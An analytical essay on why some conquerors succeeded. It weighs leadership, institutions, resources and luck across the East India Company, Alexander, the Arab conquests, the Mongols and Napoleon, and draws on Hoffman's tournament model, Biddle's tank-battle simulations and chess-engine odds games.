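The English East India Company eventually took over a large Asian state. Founded in 1600, it was a business with private shareholders and the legal right to raise armies and wage war. For most of its first 150 years it held trading posts on the coast, as the Portuguese did.

In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, seized the East India Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it and then joined a plot to overthrow Siraj. Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders, agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne, and Bengal's leading bankers supported him. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against an army that historians usually put at around 50,000. The plotters commanded much of that army, and their troops barely fought. The Company lost only a few dozen men. Mir Jafar became ruler and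 paid the Company and its officers enormous sums.

As at Cajamarca, the ratio of army sizes is a misleading measure of how well the winners fought, because the bargain mostly decided the battle. It isn't clear that the bargain depended on Clive, since the bankers and Mir Jafar had their own reasons to want a new ruler. Two days before the battle, Clive and most of his officers voted against attacking. Eyre Coote, one of the dissenters, wanted to advance at once, so another commander might also have fought at Plassey.

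The Company's victory at Buxar in 1764 owed more to its soldiers. About 7,000 men, most of them Indians trained in European drill, defeated a much larger alliance that included the Mughal emperor. The next year, eight years after Plassey, the emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes from more than 20 million people in Bengal and two neighbouring regions.

This conquest was rapid, but the Company had already traded in Bengal for more than a century, knew the local politics and could call on Britain's navy.

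Bengal's taxes then paid for more Indian soldiers. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India, and by the early nineteenth century it had well over 100,000 troops. Cumulative conquest requires turning conquered territory into usable strength, and the Company could do this because Bengal already had a working tax system and India had many professional soldiers looking for an employer.

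Even with these advantages, the Company took generations to conquer the rest of India. An army from Mysore, in the south, destroyed a Company force at Pollilur in 1780, and the Company finally defeated Mysore in 1799, in their fourth war. It fought another three wars against the Marathas, who dominated much of central and western India, before it broke their power in 1818. It annexed the Punjab in 1849, 92 years after Plassey. Clive had left India in 1767, so others led most of the conquest. The Company's success therefore depended much more on its revenue and organizational methods than on an exceptional leader.

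### Hoffman's tournament

Historians disagree about whether Europeans had a military advantage before they industrialised. Hoffman, an economic historian, thinks they did. By his figures, Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land by 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun. He credits what he calls the gunpowder technology, which includes guns, armed ships, fortresses, and the training and organisation needed to use them.

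His explanation for Europe's lead is that its kings competed in something like a sports tournament, in which contestants make enormous efforts for a prize that only one can win. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, turns this into a model. Two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Any ruler who takes part pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and a tax system. If both take part, each then chooses how many resources z to spend on the war. Each unit costs him c, which is largely a political cost, because nobles and taxpayers resist. His chance of winning equals his share of total spending, as in the ratio form with μ equal to 1. Ruler 1 can therefore expect to gain

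P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

When each ruler makes his best choice given what the other does, their total spending is

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

If ruler 2 has the higher political cost, he fights only when

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If both rulers have a political cost of 1, the prize only has to be worth 40 for both to fight, so they fight and spend 50 between them. If ruler 2's political cost rises to 3, he would need a prize of 160, so he stays out. Ruler 1 then wins unopposed and has no reason to spend anything on fighting. If both have a political cost of 5, they fight but spend only 10 between them.

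Hoffman adds that armies improved their weapons by using them and learning from mistakes, so heavy spending on war produced better weapons. Evenly matched rulers who could raise money easily, as in Europe, would improve their weapons fastest. An empire with no equal nearby would have less reason to spend, which may help explain why China fell behind after inventing gunpowder weapons. Rulers who fought constantly but struggled to raise money would also improve their weapons slowly. This could explain why India's many eighteenth-century wars produced few innovations of their own.

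The evidence on spending fits the model. Between 1550 and 1600, the main European powers were at war 71 percent of the time on average. In the 1780s, war took about 7 percent of France's output and 12 percent of Britain's, well over twice the share in China. But the model leaves much unexplained. Daudin's (2016) review of Hoffman's book notes that the model gives all rulers the same prize, while the book describes European kings as valuing glory more than other rulers did. If the value of the prize can vary this way, one can explain almost any amount of war by supposing that the rulers wanted to win more.

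In *Dumb Luck in Historical Development*, Vollrath reads Hoffman as saying that Europe met the conditions for rapid improvement by historical accident. Hoffman himself suggests that China might have conquered the world if Charlemagne's heirs had kept Europe united and the Mongols had not conquered China.

### Sharman's reply

Sharman, a political scientist, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority on land in Asia or Africa before the late 1700s. *Empires of the Weak*, the Asian Review of Books' review of his 2019 book, reports his argument that improvements in European warfare can't explain conquests overseas, because wars in Europe came to depend on huge state armies while small, semi-private bands did most of the conquering abroad. Portugal and Spain did send large armies to North Africa, but those campaigns failed. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* argues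 that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states.

Hoffman's best answer is that the allies are evidence that the technology worked. Every large state has discontented subjects and rivals, but they will risk joining a few hundred foreigners only if the foreigners look likely to win. Tlaxcala, which wanted Cortés for his weapons, fits this account. Hoffman also points out that Asian rulers bought European guns and hired European experts, which they would have had little reason to do if they had nothing to learn.

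This answer works well for Mexico, but less well for Bengal, where the plotters may have wanted the Company's money and backing as much as its muskets. It also relies on Hoffman's very broad definition of technology, which includes everything that made victory more likely, from weapons to administration. Under that definition, the winners almost automatically had better technology.

Sharman can reply that the 35 percent figure is misleading because it includes Europe itself, which is 8 percent of the world's land, and because most of the rest lay in the Americas and Russian Asia. Hoffman acknowledges that estimates for 1800 depend on how much of their claimed territory there Europeans actually controlled. Spain, for instance, claimed the Mapuche's land but did not rule it. In the same period the Ottoman, Mughal and Chinese empires were far larger than any state in Europe, and Europeans mostly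 traded with them on those empires' terms.

But Sharman grants Europeans a clear advantage at sea. Their ships had heavier guns, stronger hulls and better rigging, and they repeatedly beat larger Asian fleets. Hoffman cites research suggesting that by 1700 European warships were probably better than Chinese ones, but European infantry drill was no better than Chinese drill. The two therefore agree more than their titles suggest, and they mainly disagree about how much an advantage in ships and fortresses could achieve on land.

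The timing of European expansion in Asia supports Sharman on that point. From 1500, Europeans stayed near the coast for about 250 years, with exceptions such as the Philippines. If a growing lead in gunpowder weapons had been enough for conquest, their territory should have grown steadily over that period. Ships and forts let them hold the coast, as Hoffman's account would predict, but the East India Company conquered the interior of India only after it had Bengal's taxes and an army of Indian soldiers.

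## Alexander, the Arab armies, the Mongols and Napoleon

The East India Company kept conquering India long after Clive had left, so its success did not depend on him. We can check more famous conquerors the same way, by asking what each leader inherited and what happened once he was gone. If an army was winning before its leader took command and kept winning after he died, it probably owed more to its methods than to him.

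### What Philip left to Alexander

Philip II became king of Macedon, in northern Greece, around 359 BCE, just after his brother and 4,000 Macedonian soldiers died in battle. When Philip died 23 years later, Macedon dominated Greece. He had armed his infantry with the sarissa, a six-metre pike, and trained it to work with heavy cavalry. The pikemen held the enemy in place while the horsemen charged a flank or a gap.

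The invasion of Persia was Philip's plan too. A league of Greek states had chosen him to lead the war, and about 10,000 of his men were already in Asia under his general Parmenion when a bodyguard murdered Philip in 336 BC. Alexander was 20 at the time, and two years later he crossed into Asia with roughly 40,000 soldiers. In his three major battles against the Persians, Parmenion commanded the left wing while Alexander led the charge on the right.

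Alexander had an excellent army but very little money. Ancient writers report that he set out with 70 talents of silver, a little under two tons, and food for about a month. Three years later he seized at least 40,000 talents in the Persian city of Susa, and the plunder from his early victories funded the later ones.

The historian Donald Engels studied how this army fed itself. Ancient writers hardly mention supplies, so he began with the terrain and the needs of men and animals, then looked for confirmation in the ancient accounts. *Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army* (Bagnall, 1980), a review of Engels's book of the same title, explains the two limits he found. An army without motor vehicles could carry food for only seven to ten days, however many pack animals it brought, because the animals ate too. It also couldn't fetch food by land from more than four days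 away, because on a longer round trip the animals would eat as much as they could carry. If four days out and four back use up the load, a depot two days away can deliver only about half of what it sends.

Alexander's army coped with these limits better than other armies did. Bagnall gives much of the credit to Philip and to officers such as Parmenion, but still concludes that Alexander was the genius behind the supply system. This is hard to establish from Engels's evidence, which shows that the army was fed but not who organized the supplies. An experienced staff following Philip's methods might have left much the same evidence. History Hit's *How Did Alexander the Great Sustain His Army?* offers a reasonable compromise, in which Alexander inherited the system and adapted it to Asia.

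### Could Parmenion have conquered Persia?

Persia was vulnerable in the 330s BC, though it wasn't collapsing. A courtier had murdered two kings in quick succession, and Darius III came to the throne in the same year as Alexander. Egypt, which Persia had reconquered only about ten years earlier, surrendered without a fight. But Darius could still raise two large armies, and Alexander defeated both.

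The Greeks had also long known that Persia was weak in battle. In 401 BCE, about 10,000 Greek mercenaries marched almost to Babylon and fought their way home. Nobody managed to exploit this weakness for two generations, perhaps because nobody before Philip had brought most of Greece under one command.

Parmenion is the obvious general to consider when asking whether someone else could have matched Alexander, because he commanded in Asia before Alexander arrived. In 335 BC a Persian army under Memnon, a Greek general, drove Parmenion's troops back towards the straits. This is weak evidence that Alexander's skill was decisive, since Parmenion had only about a quarter of Alexander's later force and his king had just died.

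During peace talks after Alexander's second great victory, Darius offered him a huge ransom for his captured family and all the land west of the Euphrates. In one story, Parmenion said that he would accept if he were Alexander, and Alexander replied that he would too, if he were Parmenion. The story may be invented, since the writers who told it tended to make Parmenion look timid. But accepting would have been sensible, and many able commanders would have done so. This suggests that an ordinary leader with Philip's army might well have won Turkey, Syria and perhaps Egypt, but that the conquest of Iran and the march to India depended on Alexander's ambition as well as his ability.

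Part of the Persian government also changed sides. Mazaeus, who had commanded a wing of Darius's army, surrendered Babylon, and Alexander made him its governor. This fits Taagepera's suspicion that Alexander took over an empire more than he created one.

Alexander died in Babylon in 323 BCE, leaving a half-brother who was unfit to rule and a son not yet born. His generals fought over the empire for about forty years and split it into several kingdoms. At first they used armies very like his, and the Macedonian dynasty in Egypt lasted until 30 BCE. The army's methods outlived Alexander, but the expansion stopped. This could be because nobody else had his talent, or because his generals had no accepted heir to obey and used their armies against each other.

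### The Arab conquests after Muhammad

Muhammad died in 632, before his followers conquered anything outside Arabia. By 651 they had destroyed the Persian empire and taken Syria and Egypt from the Byzantine empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman empire.

The Byzantine and Persian empires were exhausted after fighting each other from 602 to 628, a war in which each invaded the other's heartland. Plague then struck Mesopotamia, where the Persians had their capital. It killed King Kavad II a few months after he had murdered most of his family to secure the throne, and several rulers followed him within four years. The Byzantines had little money left for Syria, and their garrisons on the desert frontier were few and small.

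The historian Hugh Kennedy gives this exhaustion great weight. According to *The Crescent and the Scimitar*, a review of his book *The Great Arab Conquests* in First Things, he finds it hard to imagine such success if Muhammad had set out in 600. Christianity Today's review, *Before the Crusades*, goes further and says the book makes the conquests look close to "a foregone conclusion".

Byzantine exhaustion explains why someone could take Syria, but not why the Arabs could keep it. The Byzantines had recently lost Syria and Egypt to the Persians and won both back, so anyone watching in 636 had good reason to expect another recovery.

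The Arab armies were small, though not as small as Pizarro's. Most had close to 15,000 men, according to First Things. The general Amr ibn al-As entered Egypt with perhaps 4,000, and after reinforcements he may have had only 8,000 when he beat a Byzantine army of around 20,000 at Heliopolis in 640. The most lopsided figures are suspect. Al-Baladhuri, in *The Battle Of The Yarmuk (636) and After*, gives the Byzantines about 200,000 men in the battle that decided the fate of Syria. But he was a Muslim historian writing more than two centuries later, and the exhausted Byzantine Empire could hardly have raised or fed such an army.

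Small armies could hold so much land partly because many cities surrendered on terms, usually keeping their property and places of worship in return for tribute. Weapons and Warfare recounts that in Upper Mesopotamia the leading citizens of Edessa and Harran surrendered their cities, while the Arabs had to storm Tella and Dara. The Arabs executed every Roman they found in Dara, and Amida and several other cities quickly came to terms, so one hard siege could win several cities.

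Religious quarrels made surrender easier. Many Christians in Syria and Egypt belonged to churches that the Byzantine government condemned, and few actively resisted the Arabs, even if they disliked their new rulers. Kennedy considers this fragmented response an important cause of the Arabs' success.

### How the new state held its army together

The Arabs had raided the two empires for centuries without conquering them. In *The Early Islamic Conquests*, Donner (1981) attributes their later success to the creation of a state that could control the Arabian tribes. Its agents collected taxes from each tribe, even from nomads, whom they sometimes waited for at the wells. The agents also raised troops for the armies, and the leaders in Medina set the armies' objectives.

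The state nearly ran out of soldiers. Many tribes had rebelled after Muhammad's death, and at first the state refused to recruit the former rebels. When the wars in Iraq required more men, the caliph Umar let them enlist. Arming large groups of recently defeated men was dangerous, but they did not rebel during the conquests. Donner treats this as the strongest evidence that the state had integrated them.

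He describes several methods that kept them loyal. Some soldiers believed in the new religion and would have fought to the death for it. All the soldiers stood to gain from plunder, and soon they also received regular pay, which they would lose by rebelling. Those who had joined the war in Iraq earliest got the most. Tribal chiefs also helped the state keep track of the men, even though it was trying to weaken the tribes, because a deserter could slip away from a commander who didn't know him much more easily than from his own chief.

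Former enemies could join the Arab armies too. Umar excused Persian cavalrymen from a tax if they helped conquer Iraq, and some of them received the highest rate of pay, 2,000 silver coins a year. As in Bengal, the conquerors used the money from each province to hire soldiers for the next war.

The Arab conquests are the clearest of the four cases because they continued through several changes of command. Muhammad's first two successors, Abu Bakr and Umar, directed the early conquests. Umar removed Khalid ibn al-Walid, the most celebrated general, from the chief command in Syria. Then in 638–39 plague killed up to 25,000 Muslim soldiers and their relatives in Syria, including most of the army's high command, but the invasion of Egypt began within about a year. The conquests also continued after Umar was murdered in 644.

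The plague comes close to a natural experiment, because it killed commanders regardless of ability. But it was only one event, it struck after the decisive victories in Syria, and the general who invaded Egypt survived it. Even so, a conquest that depended on one or two brilliant men probably could not have withstood such losses.

The methods did not work everywhere. The Arabs failed to take Constantinople in 717–18, when the Byzantines burned the Arab ships with a liquid called Greek fire. The Byzantines won back much of Syria in the tenth century.

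### Temüjin's weak start

Temüjin, who later took the title Genghis Khan, began with almost nothing. His father, a minor Mongol chief, died of poison when the boy was about nine, and his followers abandoned the family. A rival clan later captured Temüjin. Most of these details come from the *Secret History of the Mongols*, a chronicle that an unknown author wrote for the ruling family, so they may exaggerate his early hardships.

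Even in the *Secret History*, Temüjin rose with other people's armies. Toghrul, a powerful ruler and an old ally of his father, lent him troops. Temüjin also lost badly at least twice, around 1187 to his former friend Jamukha and in 1203 to Toghrul himself. The second defeat left him with very few followers, but by 1206 he ruled all the tribes of Mongolia. In the gambler's ruin model, most fighters who start small fail early even with a real edge, and Temüjin nearly did. Jamukha, who had grown up with the same methods of steppe warfare, was eventually killed.

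In 1206 Temüjin organised his people into 95 units of a thousand households. Each unit could supply about a thousand soldiers. He divided the units into hundreds and tens and combined them into ten thousands. Steppe peoples had used decimal armies for more than a thousand years, but he applied the system more thoroughly. He broke up many of the defeated tribes and scattered their men among different units, so they could no longer follow their old chiefs into revolt.

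Temüjin also promoted people outside the old aristocracy. Jebe had fought against him and, in the traditional story, shot his horse in battle. Subutai, by tradition a blacksmith's son, directed more than twenty campaigns. Commanders sent sons to serve in Temüjin's guard, and the son of a commander of a thousand brought a younger brother and ten other men. The guard therefore gave Temüjin hostages and trained future officers.

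Family still mattered in Genghis Khan's army. His relatives received large shares of the troops, and many commanders passed their posts to their sons. But the army sometimes found its best generals among former enemies and blacksmiths' sons, so it was better at recognising ability than the Union army in the American Civil War.

The Mongols were no longer a small band by the time they attacked a large state. The Jin dynasty of northern China ruled about 50 million people and may have had half a million soldiers, roughly five for every Mongol soldier. That gap is large, but far smaller than the one at Cajamarca.

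### Borrowed engineers and later khans

The early Mongol armies were bad at taking cities. In 1209 they tried to flood the capital of Western Xia, a state in northwestern China, and flooded their own camp instead. They solved this problem by recruiting people who knew siege warfare. Shimo Ming'an, for example, served on the Jin side at the battle of Yehuling in 1211, defected to the Mongols, and helped command the siege that took the Jin capital, Zhongdu, in 1215. Chinese engineers then went west with the armies that invaded Central Asia. In 1273 the Mongols took the Chinese fortress city of Xiangyang with stone-throwing machines built by experts from the Middle East.

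The Mongols therefore learned from their opponents faster than their opponents learned from them. Their own contribution was an army that could absorb foreign specialists and keep control of them, which is an institutional technique, though someone had to be willing to use it first.

Genghis Khan died in 1227. His son Ögedei completed the conquest of the Jin in 1234 and sent armies into Russia and Hungary. Later rulers took Baghdad in 1258 and completed the conquest of China in 1279. Ögedei's campaigns are weak evidence against the founder's importance, because Subutai and other generals Genghis had chosen were still in command. The conquest of southern China is better evidence, because it came half a century after Genghis's death and a new generation led it, with Subutai's grandson among the generals.

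Later Mongol armies also suffered defeats. Egypt's rulers beat a Mongol force at Ayn Jalut in 1260, and the Mongol invasions of Japan and Java failed. The Mongols' methods worked best where their horses could graze and where they could reach a government by land and capture it.

### Fifteen wet years

Grass might also explain the timing of the Mongol conquests. Each Mongol soldier took several horses on campaign, and they lived by grazing. Pederson, Hessl and colleagues (2014) argue in *Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia* that unusually wet weather produced more grass for the horses and livestock that the conquests depended on.

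Their evidence comes from 107 living and dead Siberian pines on an old lava flow in central Mongolia. The trees have hardly any soil, so they grow wide rings in wet years and narrow ones in dry years. The researchers estimated past moisture as follows:

1. They compared ring widths from 1959 to 2009 with a drought index that combines rainfall and evaporation. The rings accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the index.
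2. They fitted the relationship on half of those years and checked how well it predicted the other half, then did the same the other way round.
3. They applied it to older rings to estimate moisture in every year back to 900 CE.

No year from 1211 to 1225 was drier than the long-term average, making this the most persistent wet spell in the 1,112-year record. A severe drought occurred in the 1180s, and another began in 1226. Pederson and colleagues suggest that the earlier drought helped break up the old political order, and that the rain then let Genghis Khan gather people, herds and soldiers in one place. They call these conditions "a necessary and important factor" in his campaigns.

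If a 15-year wet spell were equally likely to begin in any year of the record, the chance of it falling entirely within Genghis Khan's reign, from 1206 to 1227, would be about 0.7 percent. This figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers did not predict a wet spell in advance. Earlier historians had suggested that drought drove the Mongols to attack their neighbours, so a 15-year drought would have seemed just as significant.

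The tree rings don't show that the rain was necessary. That would require evidence of what the Mongols would have done in ordinary weather, and no similar wet spell exists for comparison. The rings also measure moisture, not the number of horses. Most importantly, the wet years began five years after Temüjin had united the tribes, so they can't explain how he survived when he was weakest. The historian Nicola Di Cosmo, one of the researchers, was more cautious in Scientific American's *Rise of Genghis Khan Linked to Unusual Rains in Mongolia*, where he spoke of what would follow "if we can prove" that a larger state needed more productive land.

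Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s*, used tree rings from European Russia and found that 1230–38 was one of the driest periods there in 1,077 years. They argue that drought weakened farming societies and hardened the ground for cavalry. The two theories can both be true, since rain at home and drought among the enemy could both have helped the Mongols. But Yue and colleagues describe Mongolia as dry from 1218, while Pederson and colleagues describe it as wet until 1225. An explanation that credits rain for some Mongol victories and drought for others can also fit almost any weather, which makes it hard to test.

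Some of these links are loose, including the one proposed for Korea. *The Link between ENSO-like Forcing and Hydroclimate Variability of Coastal East Asia* contrasts severe drought in Korea with good rain in Mongolia, and suggests that this favoured the invaders. But the Mongol assaults it describes began in 1231, six years after Mongolia's wet spell had ended.

Lake sediments can't settle the question. Struck, Bliedtner and colleagues (2022), in *Central Mongolian lake sediments reveal new insights on climate change*, found generally dry conditions in central Mongolia from about 700 to 1300, but their two methods of dating the sediment differ by up to 246 years, so they could easily have missed a 15-year wet spell. Good grass probably helped the Mongols once they had united. This was luck, and how much it contributed is unknown.

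### The army of the French Revolution

Napoleon began his conquests from a strong position. France had about 28 million people, more than any other state in western Europe, and in 1793 its revolutionary government ordered mass conscription. About a year later, France had around 750,000 men under arms.

The Revolution also changed who could lead them, because most noble officers had left. Michel Ney, a barrel-maker's son, was not yet an officer at the start of 1792 and was a general by 1796. Napoleon, from a minor noble family in Corsica, rose from captain to general in a few months of 1793. French reformers had already divided the army into formations that could march separately and join up to fight. Napoleon later developed these into corps, small armies with their own infantry, cavalry and artillery.

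The French army was conquering territory before Napoleon commanded it. By 1795 France held Belgium and the land west of the Rhine, and had turned the Dutch Republic into a dependent state. An average French general would therefore have won some wars.

The campaigns of 1796 suggest that Napoleon was nonetheless much better than the average commander. He took over a badly supplied army on the Italian front, forced Piedmont out of the war within weeks and then beat a series of Austrian armies. That same year, Jourdan and Moreau invaded Germany with two larger French armies, and the Austrians drove both back across the Rhine. All three armies came from the same institutions. The comparison is imperfect because the commanders in Germany faced Archduke Charles, probably Austria's best general, but French methods alone can't easily explain Napoleon's success in Italy.

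Napoleon can't have been the only reason that French armies won, however, because one of his subordinates won a harder victory than he did against Prussia ten years later. On 14 October 1806 Napoleon beat part of the Prussian army at Jena, with up to 96,000 men available against about 46,000. A few miles away at Auerstedt, Marshal Louis-Nicolas Davout won with 26,000 men against about 64,000. But Davout was an unusually good commander. Another marshal, Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, had a whole corps nearby and reached neither battle in time to fight.

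### How Napoleon's enemies caught up

Napoleon's early opponents mostly fought him separately, which is the best situation for a skilled attacker according to the models. He defeated Austria and Russia in 1805 while Prussia hesitated, beat Prussia in 1806 before Russian help arrived, and defeated Austria again in 1809 without fighting Russia or Prussia.

Defeat gave Napoleon's enemies a reason to change. Prussia lost about half its territory after 1806, and the peace terms limited its army to 42,000 men. Its reformers trained recruits in rotation to build up a reserve, opened the officer corps to educated commoners and taught more flexible tactics. Austria adopted the corps system and raised a militia. These reforms took years, but they didn't require a commander as skilled as Napoleon. His advantage shrank as his enemies learned French methods, and he lost most of his best troops in Russia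 in 1812.

In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden were all fighting Napoleon, with British money. In August they had about 512,000 soldiers in the field to his 443,000, a lead of only 16 percent. They agreed on the Trachenberg Plan, under which any army that met Napoleon himself would retreat while the others attacked his marshals. Bernadotte, who had become crown prince of Sweden, was one of the commanders who carried it out.

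The plan accidentally tested how much Napoleon himself mattered. Within about two weeks that August and September, the allies beat Oudinot, Macdonald, Vandamme and Ney in separate battles. When they departed from the plan and fought Napoleon at Dresden, he won. The French soldiers, weapons and methods were broadly the same in all these battles, so the contrast suggests that Napoleon made a large difference, even compared with very experienced generals.

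It may overstate that difference. The allies chose when to fight the marshals, and Napoleon usually had the largest force and the best troops with him. He was also partly responsible for his marshals' weakness, because he had trained them more to carry out his orders than to plan their own campaigns.

His ability gained France only a few weeks. In October the allied armies converged on Leipzig with far more men and beat him, though he was commanding in person. He abdicated the following April, and by the end of 1815 France was back to roughly its borders of 1790. A ranking can therefore place him first among generals even though he lost everything he had conquered.

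### Comparing the four conquests

| | Alexander | Arab armies | Mongols | Napoleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting resources | Control of Greece, about 40,000 men, little money | A newly united Arabia, armies of about 15,000 | Almost nothing at first; about 95,000 soldiers by 1206 | The largest population in western Europe, mass conscription |
| Institutional technique | Philip's pikemen, cavalry and supply system | Tribal recruitment, regular pay, surrender on terms | Decimal army, promotion of outsiders, foreign engineers | Separate formations, careers open to talent |
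| Individual brilliance | Probably large, especially in going beyond the Euphrates | Many able leaders, none indispensable after 632 | Large in uniting the tribes, less clear later | Large in 1796 and 1813 |
| Luck | Murders at the Persian court, an inheritance at 20 | Empires exhausted by war and plague | Survival of early defeats, perhaps wet years | Revolution opened his career; enemies fought separately |
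| After the leader | Break-up, with the army's methods intact | More than a century of expansion | Expansion for about fifty years | Conquests lost in his lifetime |

If conquests continue under several commanders, this suggests that technique mattered more than any one commander's brilliance. The Arab conquests fit this pattern best, because the caliphs changed, one of them removed the most famous general, and plague killed many of the others. The later Mongol conquests fit it fairly well. But in both cases the successors began with far more territory and soldiers than the founder had, and a large state can win with less skill.

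A leader's brilliance looks more important where other commanders with the same army did worse. Napoleon's colleagues in 1796 and his marshals in 1813 are the best examples. Alexander's case is harder to judge because his successors never tried to conquer a new empire together.

Technique and brilliance are also hard to separate over a lifetime. Philip and Genghis Khan were probably brilliant at building armies that less brilliant men could use. The Macedonian army counts as technique that Alexander inherited if we measure from 336 BCE, but much of it counts as Philip's ability if we measure from 359.

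These conquerors all had tens of thousands of soldiers or a whole country behind them when they attacked the empires whose defeat made them famous. None of them overthrew a large state with a few hundred people. Temüjin began with very little, but he spent about twenty years defeating rivals of similar size before he attacked a large state.

Four cases also can't show how often a given mixture of causes leads to conquest. If each of the four causes is either strong or weak, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most a quarter of them. All four were chosen because their conquests were enormous, so the comparison selects on success. A fairer comparison would include kings who inherited good armies and achieved little with them, and steppe leaders who, like Jamukha, used similar methods and lost.

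## Tests that vary skill and resources separately

In historical comparisons, such as the one between Napoleon and his marshals in 1813, several things nearly always differ at once. In a simulation or a game, researchers can change one side's skill or resources and keep everything else the same, but these contests are much simpler than wars.

### Refighting a tank battle

In the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February 1991 during the Gulf War, part of an American armoured cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire.

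Researchers surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and reconstructed each vehicle's actions minute by minute. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) used this record to rerun the battle in Janus, a US Army combat simulator, to find out why American losses were so low.

Biddle varied whether the Iraqis made two mistakes. Tank crews had piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground, which revealed their positions and did not stop shells. Observers had failed to warn the main force, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the attack began. He also varied whether the Americans had thermal sights, which could detect tanks through the sandstorm, and control of the air, which had led Iraqi crews to shelter away from their tanks. In one run, he also spread out the American formation, as a badly trained unit might have.

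| Run | Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, air control | 2 |
| A | Neither | Thermal sights, air control | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | Thermal sights, air control | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | Thermal sights, air control | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | Air control only | 39 |
| E | Poor positions, no warning | Air control only | 16 |
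| F | Poor positions, no warning | Neither | 40 |
| G | Poor positions, no warning | Both, but a straggling formation | More than 25 |

The Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles against Iraqis who made neither mistake, even with all their technology. They lost at most three extra vehicles when the Iraqis corrected only one mistake, but nearly 50 when the Iraqis corrected both. The number of vehicles the thermal sights saved depended on whether the Iraqis had warning. Without the sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis had no warning and 37 more when they did.

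Biddle concludes that skill and technology strengthened each other, because advanced weapons made mistakes far more damaging. He also suggests that new weapons make little difference between equally skilled armies. The runs support the first claim well but don't test the second. Testing it would require a run in which skilled Iraqis faced Americans without thermal sights or air control. If the Americans again lost about 50 vehicles, their technology would have made no difference to their losses against a skilled enemy, but if they lost all 68, it would have mattered a good deal.

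Training exercises show that skill can outweigh better equipment. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, a resident force plays the enemy with simulated Soviet-type tanks. It almost always beats visiting American units equipped with the more advanced M1A1, although it also knows the ground much better than they do.

Run A raised Iraqi skill more than it appears to. Janus gives all troops American-level skill unless the user adds specific mistakes, so the Iraqis in that run also shot and coordinated as well as Americans. Real Iraqi soldiers who had only dug better holes and posted better lookouts would have done much worse than the simulated ones.

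In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answers several critics, including Daryl Press, who argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough for a one-sided victory. Biddle replies that he was instead explaining why the attackers' loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war. Press's question is closer to the one about conquest, since a conqueror has to win but doesn't have to keep losses that low. Still, a force as small as Pizarro's could not have survived many victories with heavy losses.

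Two other critics, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, objected that Biddle was generalising from one short battle. He replied that the simulations fill only about eight of the article's 40 pages, and that the rest draws on the whole war. He is right, but the simulations are the only part that changes one cause at a time. The only resource they vary is the quality of equipment. Both sides had the same number of vehicles in every run, so the study doesn't show how far skill could make up for having fewer of them.

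### Chess without a rook or a queen

Chess players have long evened out games by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without a piece. Researchers can use these games to measure how much material a given advantage in skill is worth.

Chess measures skill with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half:

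Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

A player rated 2,321 who meets opponents with an average rating of 2,166 has a 155-point advantage. Since 10^(−155/400) is about 0.41, the player's expected score is 1/1.41, or 71 percent. The formula can also be used in reverse, so anyone who scores 71 percent against such opponents has performed like a player rated 2,321.

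Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 match between club and master players and a version of Leela, a neural-network chess engine. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. In the 31 games that Leela started without one of its rooks, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

Strong players have also faced Leela at other odds and speeds. In bullet chess, each player has a minute or two for the whole game, and in blitz about three to five minutes. The results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions of the engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the queen-for-knight results, in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight.

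| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drawn match |
| Queen for knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Leela lost 20–14 |
| Queen for knight | Blitz | Felix Xie, international master | Leela won 32–25 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Classical | Players averaging 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
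| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |

Xiong was the only player to beat Leela overall in the queen-for-knight challenge, which ended in March 2026. Several other grandmasters tried and failed.

These results show roughly how much material makes up for a given difference in skill. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, a human rated about 2,400 would be evenly matched with an engine that starts without a rook, while a human would need a rating of about 2,600 if the engine were missing only a knight. He values a missing knight at roughly three pawns at the start of the game and a missing rook at roughly four. So at this level, removing one more pawn's worth of the engine's material offsets about 200 rating points.

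How much material a stronger player can give up depends heavily on the time allowed. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz, but only 2,321 in classical chess. A human rated 2,400 could expect to score about half the points against it in a classical game, by Kaufman's estimate, but only about 5 percent in blitz. The true difference may be a little smaller, because many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, but time to think can clearly make up for a large difference in ability.

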